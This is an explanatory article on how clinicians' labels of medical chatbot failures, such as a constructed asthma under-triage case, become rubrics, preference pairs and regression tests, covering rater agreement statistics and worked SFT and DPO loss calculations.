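# How clinician-identified failures are used to make language models safer

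## What is being fixed, and how a language model can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next, and many people now ask one about their health. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026 and within weeks reported that about 40 million people were using it every day, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Clinics use similar systems to check prescriptions and advise staff. Clinicians who read the output keep finding the same kinds of mistake: answers that treat an emergency as routine, clinical notes that include facts nobody mentioned, and replies that go along with a delusion. A clinician-labelled failure is an output that a qualified clinician has marked as wrong or unsafe, with a record of the kind of error and often its severity. Developers can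 turn these failures into training data, grading criteria, filters and release rules, but it is much harder to establish whether patients then come to less harm.

### Why these errors are hard to catch

Medicine and mental health care are high-stakes settings for a language model because the errors are rare, severe and often invisible to the user.

Small tests are likely to miss rare failures. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes an analysis of Danish psychiatric notes that found 38 cases of harm from chatbot use, among fewer than 0.1% of the patients. The notes include only what clinicians heard about and wrote down, so the true number may well be higher. If a dangerous answer occurs once in a thousand conversations, a reviewer who reads 500 conversations at random has about a 61% chance of seeing none, while a service with 40 million conversations a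 day would produce about 40,000 dangerous answers daily.

Errors can be rare and still cluster on the same questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions* compared 34 models and found that the most dangerous mistakes were concentrated in a few questions, with all 34 getting the worst question wrong. A user who checks one model's answer against another's may therefore find that the two agree on questions both get wrong.

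The severity of a triage error depends partly on its direction. Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the case requires, and over-triage is advice to seek more. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that under-triage can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, whereas over-triage mainly increases the use of health services. But Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* that a model that sent nearly everyone to the emergency department would look safe and have little clinical value.

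Users can't be relied on to catch wrong answers, because they mostly ask when they don't know the answer. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people chatbot answers. Only 11% accepted a wrong answer about heartburn as accurate, but 36% accepted a wrong one about a headache with disturbed vision. The researchers judged which answers were wrong themselves, without outside clinicians. A model's stated confidence doesn't help users spot errors either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), it was high in all 23 answers that under-triaged an emergency.

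### How developers build a model and change it

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. This gives the model its command of language and a great deal of medical knowledge. But the objective rewards likely text, which for asthma includes the text of forum posts as well as guidelines. Türkoğlu (2026) writes in *Large Language Models*, an introduction for engineers, that a model that predicts text well is not automatically helpful, truthful or safe.

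Post-training is the further training that shapes how the model responds to people. *WildTrace* (2026) lists three usual ingredients, which developers typically combine.

In supervised fine-tuning, people collect prompts together with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce those answers. The method needs someone to write or choose each answer, and the model never sees what a bad one looks like. (The terms vary between fields. Nazar, in *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial for clinicians, calls this step instruction fine-tuning and reserves "supervised fine-tuning" for continued pre-training on medical text.)

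Preference training instead uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation, one common method, trains the model directly on these pairs to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes fresh answers during training, a scoring procedure rates them, and the model's weights are adjusted to make the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The score can come from a fixed rule, such as whether a sum is right, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Using a second model in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, so preference training and reinforcement learning overlap. Reinforcement learning is useful for safety work partly because it scores mistakes the model actually makes, including ones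 nobody thought to write down.

All three methods depend on the people who supply the answers, comparisons or scores. For InstructGPT, an early model of this type from OpenAI, about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers did this work. Türkoğlu reports that on tasks where the model was meant to use only a supplied text, its rate of unsupported additions was 21%, compared with 41% for the older GPT-3. That is a large improvement, but answers that people prefer can still be unreliable.

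An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, usually criterion by criterion. Developers use LLM judges because doctors don't have time to grade hundreds of thousands of training answers. These judges have known biases, such as favouring longer answers or the one presented first. On one general conversation test, GPT-4's agreement with human experts fell from 85% of comparisons towards 70% when the two models being compared were close in quality. A held-out test is a set of cases that developers keep out of training and use only to measure the result. Without one, a high score may show only that the model has memorised the questions.

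### A constructed example: the asthma attack

The following case is constructed. No real patient or product stands behind it.

One evening, a man in the UK tells a general-purpose chatbot that his asthma has been getting worse since the afternoon. He has taken ten puffs of his blue reliever inhaler, one at a time, without feeling better, and he has to stop for breath in the middle of a sentence. The model replies fluently and kindly that difficulty speaking and a reliever that does not work are danger signs in an asthma attack. It then advises him to rest, keep the inhaler close and see his doctor tomorrow.

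The advice is wrong. Asthma + Lung UK's *Asthma attacks* tells adults to call 999, the emergency number, if they feel worse at any point or no better after ten puffs. But not every attack needs an ambulance. NHS Scotland's *What happens in an asthma attack and how will it be treated?* explains that symptoms mostly settle within 30 minutes of using the reliever, after which a same-day appointment is enough. The example therefore has a matching case, a man whose inhaler worked, and a good fix must not change the model's answer to him.

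Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar pattern in ChatGPT Health. Its explanations mentioned early signs of respiratory failure and then discounted them. Of the 33 answers to emergency cases that recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, 28 were about asthma. It is less clear how often ordinary users would get such an answer, because the test made the model choose one of four letters. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested five other models on a new asthma case. Three chose the letter for emergency care in at most 24% of runs, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in free text. However, on the original study's emergency cases, the models scored worse with free text than with letters, and the researchers did not have access to ChatGPT Health itself. It is therefore worth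 finding out how much of a failure comes from the test before changing the model.

### From a failure to a fix

Someone finds a failure, a clinician labels it, and the team groups it with similar failures and chooses a fix. The team then retests the model, releases the new version and monitors it in use. Monitoring turns up new failures, which go through the same steps.

Labelling the asthma answer takes some judgment. *MedFailBench* (2026), a set of safety tests that clinicians built, has one category for missed urgent escalation and another for reassurance despite unresolved red flags, and the answer fits both. Reviewers have to choose the primary reason, so two reviewers may label the same answer differently.

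How a team groups failures affects which fix it chooses. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) separates how a system failed from why it failed. Of the 178 failures it describes, 86% came from poor handling of context, such as not adjusting a protocol to the patient, and the rest came from wrong facts. The asthma answer is also a failure to handle context. The model stated the relevant knowledge but did not get from the danger signs to the right action, so giving it a guideline on those signs would probably change little. A team that filed the case under "asthma knowledge" would likely train on asthma facts and see the failure again.

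Retesting has to cover more than the original failure, because a change that fixes under-triage may cause over-triage. Developers also update models often, and an update made for an unrelated purpose can undo a fix that has already been released.

### Where a fix can act

A fix can act on the model's weights, on the system around the model, or on the rules for its use.

Further training changes the model's weights, so it affects every conversation. This makes it appealing but also risky, because nobody can fully predict how else the model's behavior will change.

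The system around the model includes its standing instructions, the documents that software retrieves for it, and run-time safeguards. These safeguards are checks outside the weights that act during use, such as a classifier that flags dangerous messages or a router that passes them to another model or to a person. Developers can add or remove such a check in a day, but it has no effect on messages it fails to recognise.

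Rules for use limit what people may do with the software without changing the software itself. Xiao and colleagues conclude from their tests that general-purpose models should not independently determine emergency triage, and a health service could adopt that rule immediately. The rule would have little effect on someone using a model at home. The familiar equivalent for home users is a disclaimer, but Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people intended to seek a second opinion.

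The asthma failure can feed several of these fixes at once:

- For a corrected answer, a clinician writes the reply the man should have received, telling him to call 999 now, sit up, and repeat the inhaler steps if no ambulance has come after ten minutes.
- For a preference pair, the team stores his message with the clinician's reply marked as better and the "see your doctor tomorrow" reply marked as worse.
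- For a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for one prompt, a clinician might give 10 points for telling him to call 999 now, 3 for explaining why, and minus 10 for any advice to wait.
- For a classifier label, a clinician tags his message as a possible life-threatening breathing problem, and a small separate model learns from many such tags to flag similar messages.
- For a regression test, the team stores the message with a pass condition and runs it again on every new version to see whether the failure has returned.

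The first four provide material for a fix, while the regression test checks whether a fix worked, and these two uses interfere with each other. Once the man's message has been used in training, the model may answer it correctly only by recalling the answer. The stored message can still reveal whether the old failure has returned, but it no longer provides much evidence of how the model will respond to the next patient.

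### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When a developer announces that a problem is fixed, the word can stand for any of three claims.

In the narrowest sense, a fix means that the model now answers the man's message correctly. The team can show this only by running the message many times. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

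A broader claim is that the type of failure is fixed. Supporting it requires held-out cases with different wording and different people, such as a mother writing about her teenage son or someone who mentions the inhaler only in passing, along with matched cases in which the inhaler worked. The team also has to define the type. It might be severe asthma, or any emergency that shows in how a patient's condition develops over hours. The second definition would include diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood and the other condition that ChatGPT Health under-triaged. The type can hardly be emergencies in general, because Ramaswamy and colleagues saw no under-triage in textbook cases such as stroke and anaphylaxis. A wider definition requires more cases to support the claim.

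The third claim is that patients are safer, and better answers from the model don't establish this. When Bean and colleagues gave three models full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models for help named one in fewer than 34.5%. Some left out symptoms, and some didn't use a correct suggestion. The man with asthma might never mention the ten puffs. Patients could also become safer without the model improving, for instance if a router passes every message about breathlessness to a nurse.

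Direct evidence on patients is scarce. Reiter notes that no government yet requires companies to report harm from chatbots, as many do for medicines and medical devices, and that vendors keep the usage data. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe a trial of more than 9,000 patients in Kenya whose clinicians worked with or without a model's advice. Notes and treatment plans were better with the advice, but the rate of treatment failure did not differ significantly. They report that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events as rare as hospital admission or death.

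## How clinicians' judgments become usable labels

Before a developer can train on the asthma answer, someone has to find it, decide what kind of mistake it contains and how serious it is, and write what the model should have said. If several clinicians do this and disagree, someone also has to decide whose label to use.

### Collecting the conversations

Records of real chatbot use are an obvious source of data because they show what people ask. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 103,575 questions people had asked chatbots, each with a pair of answers, and kept the 7,034 that were medical. Users had already marked which answer they preferred. Physicians who judged the same pairs agreed with the users only 60 to 64% of the time, so a user's approval is weak evidence that a doctor would approve.

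Ordinary traffic contains few dangerous answers, so developers also try to provoke them. In red teaming, people write messages intended to make the model fail. *MedFailBench*, built by a physician, includes prompts that leave out something a doctor would need, such as a blood pressure reading or a lab result, to test whether the model detects the omission. OpenAI built its mental health tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. Collections like these help developers identify failures but can't show how often those failures occur in ordinary use.

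A simulated patient is a language model instructed to play a patient or user in a test conversation. It can produce long conversations cheaply and without anyone's medical records, but it doesn't always play its part as instructed. VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, uses simulated patients. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 90 of the test's conversations, which used ten patient profiles. Their ratings matched the intended level of risk 72% of the time, but the intended level of openness about it only 37% of the time. They also found the patients' writing only somewhat realistic. The mismatch in openness is a problem because chatbots have more difficulty recognising suicidal thoughts when people hint at them than when they state them, and the test can't reliably simulate people who hint.

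### Naming the error and grading its severity

An error taxonomy is the agreed list of failure types, with definitions, that clinicians use when they label. *MedFailBench* has six types, which it calls safety gates:

- Missed urgent escalation: the answer fails to send the patient for urgent assessment.
- Unsafe remote dosing: the answer implies a change of medication without the facts needed to decide on one.
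- Unsafe discharge reassurance: the answer reassures the patient although red flags remain unresolved.
- Evidence fabrication or overclaim: the answer invents support for a claim or overstates it.
- Unsafe protocol execution detail: the answer turns general guidance into operational steps.
- Source support gap: the answer has a problem with its sources that someone needs to check.

Missed urgent escalation is the most common gate, with 16 of the 44 cases, and four cases still have no gate. Giving each failure only one gate makes counting easy but hides the second fault in answers like the asthma one. VERA-MH avoids this by rating each conversation separately on five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the person to human help, holds a supportive conversation and keeps to the limits of an AI.

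Severity needs a separate scale. *MedFailBench* uses one from 1, for awkward wording, to 5, for high-risk unsafe framing. Level 4 covers answers that could delay urgent evaluation, and level 5 includes those that put off emergency care. "See your doctor tomorrow" fits both descriptions, so two clinicians could agree on what was wrong with the asthma answer and still give it different scores. How often that would happen is unknown, since a single physician reviewed every case. VERA-MH has three levels: best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, and high potential for harm, plus a "not relevant" option. The rating on each dimension is based on the chatbot's worst behavior, so several good suggestions about finding help can't make up for a missing crisis line.

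### Writing down the right answer

A label that marks an answer as wrong doesn't specify what the model should do instead, so a clinician also has to write a corrected answer or a rubric. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is the best-known collection of physician-written rubrics. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who practise in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total. Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and 10 points, according to Borgohain and Mariathas's *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) adds that HealthBench is organised into seven themes and five axes of evaluation, and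 that 1,000 of the conversations form a harder subset.

A rubric replaces a broad question, such as "Is this a good answer?", with specific ones, such as "Does it tell the patient to call 999 now?", which a second clinician or an LLM judge can check against the text. Physicians still have to decide which criteria to include and how much each should count, and they decide differently. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how clinicians' rubrics ranked the same set of AI outputs. The typical rank correlation between two clinicians was 0.38 to 0.57, meaning their rubrics ordered roughly 70 to 80% of pairs of outputs the same way and the rest differently.

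### Reducing a long dialogue to a single question

Many failures happen partway through a long conversation, which makes them awkward to reuse. A score for the whole conversation doesn't show which reply went wrong, and another model put through the same consultation will steer it somewhere else. Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, built an automatic pipeline, MedMistake, that turns such mistakes into single questions:

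1. One language model plays a patient and another plays the doctor.
2. Two LLM judges score the conversation on 105 dimensions, such as medication safety, and point to specific mistakes.
3. A model turns the low scores into mistake records, each with what the doctor did or failed to do, the clinical context and the consequence.
4. The model writes a short message in everyday language that should trigger the same mistake, using only facts that the patient volunteered.
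5. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the message. If either repeats the mistake, the question stays. If neither does, the pipeline can write a harder version and try again.

In one example, the doctor model generated a response proposing an SSRI antidepressant and stating that there were no major interactions, although the patient was taking ibuprofen, which can cause bleeding in the gut when combined with an SSRI. The resulting question is a message from an anxious patient who mentions ibuprofen among several other medicines.

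The pipeline found 7,010 mistakes, and at least one of the two models repeated 3,390 of them. Some of the other 3,620 came from other models in the conversations. Others may have been one-off errors or may have depended on the course of a long conversation. The share repeated ranged from 74% for mistakes in patient safety and triage to 3% for mistakes in lifestyle advice.

Medical experts then checked 299 of the repeated mistakes and confirmed 215, of which 211 were distinct. If a similar share of the unchecked mistakes is invalid, that would be about 870, so the full set needs further review before it is used for training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, did all the judging, extraction, writing and grading, so any mistake it can't recognise is missing from the collection. The questions are also skewed towards the failures of the two models used to select them. Gemini 2.5 Pro later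 got 20% right, while GPT-5.2, which had no part in the selection, got 53%.

The conversion can also make a problem easier for a model. In a real conversation, the man with asthma might mention his ten puffs early on and his trouble speaking twenty messages later. A single question puts the two facts side by side, so a model could answer it correctly and still miss the emergency in the original conversation.

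### Checking an LLM judge against clinicians

Developers who want an LLM judge to apply clinicians' standards to thousands of conversations need to know whether clinicians would give the same labels. Bentley and colleagues tested this for VERA-MH. Three of six clinicians independently rated each of the 90 conversations without knowing which chatbot had taken part. They used a form with 30 specific items, and the judge received the same items and instructions.

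The clinicians had to agree with one another first, or there would have been no standard to hold the judge to. Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how far beyond chance, independent clinicians give the same output the same label. Bentley and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than if the same ratings had been assigned at random. The clinicians reached 0.77, above the researchers' preset minimum of 0.70. For each rating, the researchers then took the label that at least two of the three clinicians had chosen as the consensus. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, reached an alpha of 0.81 against this consensus, and three other models reached between 0.77 and 0.82.

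The judges did less well on the worst failures. When the clinicians' consensus was a high potential for harm, the judges gave the same rating 77 to 85% of the time. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians ranged from 0.92 on its own conversations to 0.71 on those of Gemini 3, though there were only 30 conversations from each chatbot. A judge that works on one kind of material may not work on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a model for checking medical concepts whose chance-corrected agreement with human annotators fell from 0.78 to 0.24 on concepts that had been altered.

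All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. They trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Clinicians without that shared preparation might agree less.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the rating scales and practising together, then rated 360 replies from four models to invented messages about mental health. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, correctness and empathy.

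The main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies:

intraclass correlation = variance between replies ÷ (variance between replies + variance between raters + leftover variance)

The reliability coefficient for the psychiatrists' scores would be 1 if all three had given each reply the same score. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening, and a common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor. For all the factors together it was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies, and the rest reflected the raters or chance. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the coefficient to 0.525, but this only helps if their disagreements are random errors that cancel out.

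On the boundaries factor, which covers whether a reply makes the limits of an AI clear, the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha = −0.203). Jafari and colleagues describe a pattern in which others systematically scored low where one rater scored high. A simpler explanation is that the psychiatrists applied different standards, not that they held opposite views of the same replies. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while Rater A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. A difference like this can make alpha negative even if the raters never contradict each other about which reply is better. For example, if one rater always gave 4 and another always gave 2, their alpha would be about −1, because they would differ on every reply, whereas shuffled scores would match half the time.

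In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained their standards. Rater C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot can't know how isolated someone is or what help they can reach. Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The raters also had different general priorities, though all three approaches are recognisable in psychiatric practice. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Rater B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. Rater C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances.

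Agreement among raters was poor on every topic and somewhat poorer on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. Scores for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts were on average 0.598 points from the raters' mean, compared with 0.566 for self-harm. Disagreement was slightly wider on replies that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602, and narrowest on replies about ADHD, at 0.461. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

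Each philosophy is represented by only one of the three raters, who described it after the scoring was over. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so we don't know how consistent each one's scores were. Such inconsistency can be a large source of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Rater C's scores for boundaries are too uniform for inconsistency to explain the disagreement there, but it could explain some of the disagreement on other factors.

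### Why the agreement figures are not comparable

Other groups of clinicians seem to have agreed with each other much more than these psychiatrists did, but part of the difference comes from how agreement was measured. To make the results comparable, the last column of the table gives the share of cases in which two clinicians gave the same label. For VERA-MH, HealthBench and ClinAlign, this share is calculated from the published counts of unanimous and split labels.

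| Source | What each clinician decided | Published figure | Same label from two clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues (VERA-MH) | One of four ratings on each of five dimensions | Alpha of 0.77 | About 83% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas (HealthBench) | Whether an answer meets one criterion | 22.5% of cases split | About 77% |
| Lyu and colleagues (ClinAlign) | Which of two answers is better | Kappa of 0.47 | About 70% |
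| Jafari and colleagues | A score from 1 to 5 on each of eight factors | Intraclass correlation of 0.087 to 0.295 | 33% for Raters A and C |

ClinAlign's kappa of 0.47 looks far worse than the 71 to 77% agreement among the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, a figure reported in The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). Yet any two of ClinAlign's physicians chose the same answer about 70% of the time. Kappa is lower because it removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

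kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how common each label is. If OpenAI's clinicians had each approved half of the replies, 71 to 77% agreement would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they had each approved 80%, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28.

Other studies define agreement more loosely. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) counted two clinicians as agreeing when their scores were within one point, which happened 63 to 93% of the time. Two people scoring at random on a five-point scale would agree by this definition 52% of the time. *MedHELM* (2025) adjusted for each clinician's leniency before calculating an intraclass correlation, which removes the kind of difference that separated Raters A and C. Borgohain and Mariathas give its result as 0.43. That figure is for the average of two clinicians'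 scores, and the equivalent for a single clinician is about 0.27, almost the same as the psychiatrists' overall 0.269.

So the psychiatrists' result is less of an outlier than it first appears, but the gap between 33% and 83% is too wide for statistics alone to explain. The tasks also differed. VERA-MH's clinicians answered specific questions, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, while Jafari's psychiatrists graded broad qualities such as empathy. HealthBench's physicians also judged one criterion at a time, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that which physician was judging explained only 2.4% of the variation in their labels. Specific questions probably make clinicians more consistent, though none of these studies tested that by giving the same clinicians both kinds of question.

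Some disagreement comes from the case itself. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 28% of cases in which the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded. The figure was 13% both for cases with no uncertainty and for cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. A team whose reviewers keep disagreeing should therefore check whether the conversation is clear and contains enough information. Fixing these problems won't remove most of the disagreement, since this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation.

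### Training on disputed labels

The simplest way to resolve a disagreement is to have the clinicians discuss it. In ClinAlign, a second physician audited every rubric, which was revised until both physicians agreed. This works well for oversights, such as a missed drug interaction. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have helped the psychiatrists in their study, because one of them would have had to give up a defensible position, and a long discussion might produce conformity rather than a better answer.

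Majority vote, which Lyu and colleagues used to choose the better answer in each pair, also works best for slips. If three clinicians are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if they hold different standards, the vote mostly reflects who was on the panel. Two psychiatrists like Rater C would outvote one like Rater A on nearly every reply, and replacing one of the two with another like Rater A would reverse those labels. Averaging is no better, since it turns a 4 and a 2 into a 3, which neither psychiatrist thinks is right. A vote also can't settle a disagreement between two clinicians, and 94% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas studied had only two.

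A developer can instead keep only the criteria that physicians agree are important. HealthBench Consensus, a version of HealthBench that OpenAI released along these lines, is limited to highly validated criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This gives cleaner labels, but clinicians who accept a criterion can still disagree about whether an answer meets it. The 22.5% of cases that split physicians all involved 34 consensus criteria. Dropping those cases as well would leave mostly easy ones, because physicians disagree about answers that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. It would also remove a larger share of the replies about suicide than of those about ADHD.

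Jafari and colleagues would rather keep the disagreement. They propose that clinicians state their approach before they start rating, and that developers store that approach with each rating. A model can then learn to predict how clinicians with each approach would rate a reply. A crisis line could give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers, and a reply on which clinicians disagree sharply could go to a person for review. But a chatbot has to send one reply, so someone still has to choose the weights, and the makers of a general-purpose model don't know whether the next user is curious or in danger. Predicting each approach's ratings reliably would also require data from many more than three psychiatrists.

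The remaining option is to write a policy first and have clinicians label replies against it. OpenAI calls its policies taxonomies, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* describes them as detailed guides to what ideal and undesired replies look like in sensitive conversations. A policy could settle the boundaries dispute by stating whether a reply must remind the user that it comes from an AI. Raters A and C would then probably agree on whether a reply complies, even if one of them thought the rule was wrong. High agreement would show only that the policy was clear, not that it was good. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time, which suggests that policies also leave room for interpretation.

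None of these studies compared these methods by training models on the same disputed labels, so the choice has to depend on why the clinicians disagree. For the asthma answer, a written policy is clearly best, because national guidance already settles when to call 999, and a reviewer's preference for waiting shouldn't count. Majority vote is reasonable where clinicians share a standard and sometimes misapply it. Where they hold different standards, as on boundaries, a developer still has to pick one, but it can publish the choice and keep the dissenting labels so that a later team can revisit the decision without starting again.

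## Training on corrected answers and on preferred answers

Once clinicians agree that the asthma answer is wrong and one of them writes a corrected answer, a developer can use it to train the model. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the corrected answer, while preference training also uses the faulty one.

### Learning from the corrected answer

A loss is a number that training tries to lower. In supervised fine-tuning, it is the negative log-probability of the corrected answer:

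loss = −log P(corrected answer | message)

The model writes one token at a time, so the loss is a sum with one term for each token. Suppose the clinician's reply contains "call 999", and after "call" the model gives "999" a probability of 2%. That token adds −ln(0.02) = 3.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the token adds 0.7.

Making "999" more likely makes the alternatives at that point less likely overall, but the loss doesn't distinguish between them, even though "your doctor" would be dangerous and "an ambulance" would be fine. The loss also gives "999" no extra weight for being important, since an unusual greeting with a probability of 2% also adds 3.9. The calculation doesn't include the faulty reply, so the loss doesn't reflect that the reply's list of danger signs was right and only its advice was wrong.

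### Learning from a pair of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model. Its loss for one preference pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

margin = [log P(preferred) − log P_ref(preferred)] − [log P(rejected) − log P_ref(rejected)]

P is an answer's probability under the model in training, and P_ref is its probability under the reference model. The first bracket measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The margin is the first minus the second. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, which controls how quickly the loss levels off as the margin grows. A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference.

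Here is one update on the asthma pair, with invented log-probabilities, β = 0.1 and a larger step than a real update would take:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the "call 999 now" reply | −62 | −60 |
| Log-probability of the "see your doctor tomorrow" reply | −48 | −51 |
| Margin | 0 | 2 − (−3) = 5 |
| σ(β × margin) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Before the update, the model is identical to the reference, so the margin is 0. The loss pushes the preferred reply's log-probability up and the rejected reply's down with equal strength, β × (1 − σ), which is 0.05 before the update and 0.038 after it. The push weakens as the margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs the model hasn't yet learned.

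The loss has fallen by about a third, but the dangerous reply is still about 8,000 (e^9) times more likely than the safe one. This is because DPO measures movement away from the reference, which gave the wrong reply a much higher probability. The margin would have to exceed 14 for the safe reply to become more likely. At that point the push would still be 0.02 with β = 0.1, but only about 0.0005 with β = 0.5, so training on this pair would almost have stopped. The best β depends on the model and the data. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and chose between them on a separate set of cases.

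The loss can also fall while the correct answer becomes less likely. If the two log-probabilities had dropped to −64 and −55, the margin would again be 5 and the loss 0.47, but the lost probability would have gone to replies that no clinician has seen. This is one reason to fine-tune on the corrected answers first, as Savage and colleagues did, and to track the preferred answer's probability during DPO.

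The advantage over supervised fine-tuning is clearest when the two replies begin with the same words. The probabilities of those words are identical in both brackets and cancel out, so only the text from the first difference onwards affects the loss. If both asthma replies start with the same correct explanation of the danger signs, the model learns only from the change in advice. But if the clinician has also made the reply shorter and warmer, the model learns those changes too, because the loss can't separate them from the safety correction.

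### Where the pairs come from

Clinicians can rank several answers to the same message. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and choosing between answers takes less effort than writing one. But a ranking only shows which answer is better. If one reply tells the man with asthma to see his doctor tomorrow and another tells him to wait a week, the first ranks higher, and DPO raises its probability relative to the second.

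A developer can also start with a correct answer and insert an error. In the asthma case, the developer would copy the clinician's reply and change only "call 999 now" to "see your doctor tomorrow". The pair then isolates the error, and the developer can make many pairs from one good answer. Savage and colleagues similarly made rejected answers for medical exam questions by picking a wrong multiple-choice option at random. The review *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes a more targeted use, in which Banerjee and colleagues trained a radiology-report model to stop inventing comparisons with earlier scans. GPT-4 curated the pairs, and the model learned to avoid these inventions without losing clinical accuracy.

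Inserted errors are only useful if they resemble mistakes the model makes. Making a wrong answer less likely changes little if the model would almost never give it. Labelled failures avoid this problem because the model, or one like it, produced them.

The third source is clinicians' everyday editing. Many clinics use ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note. A clinician then corrects the draft before signing it. The draft can serve as the rejected answer and the signed note as the preferred one, without taking any more of clinicians' time.

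### What clinicians' edits teach

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 de-identified encounters from a commercial ambient scribe, covering more than 50 specialties. It estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit, a change that nothing in the model's input supports. For example, a clinician might add a lab result that the model never received. Even if the edit is accurate, a model trained to produce the edited note learns to write lab results that aren't in its input. Training on corrections can therefore increase the kind of invented facts that clinicians were trying to remove.

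Jeong and colleagues split each revised note into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each have a single purpose. They classify each edit by whether it changes clinical content, whether the input supports it, and whether it reflects a general standard or one clinician's preferences. They then undo the edits that are unsupported or reflect personal preference, and train on what remains.

Because real edits to clinical notes are not public, they tested this on simulated ones. Three small open models drafted summaries for 5,821 hospital admissions, and GPT-5.5 revised each draft to match the summary a clinician had originally written. Fine-tuning on the unfiltered revisions brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but added unsupported content. Filtering the revisions kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported content. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of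 the simulated edits and judged all of them reasonable, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The filter has not been tested on real edits, and it can't supply the missing lab result, which requires connecting the scribe to the lab system.

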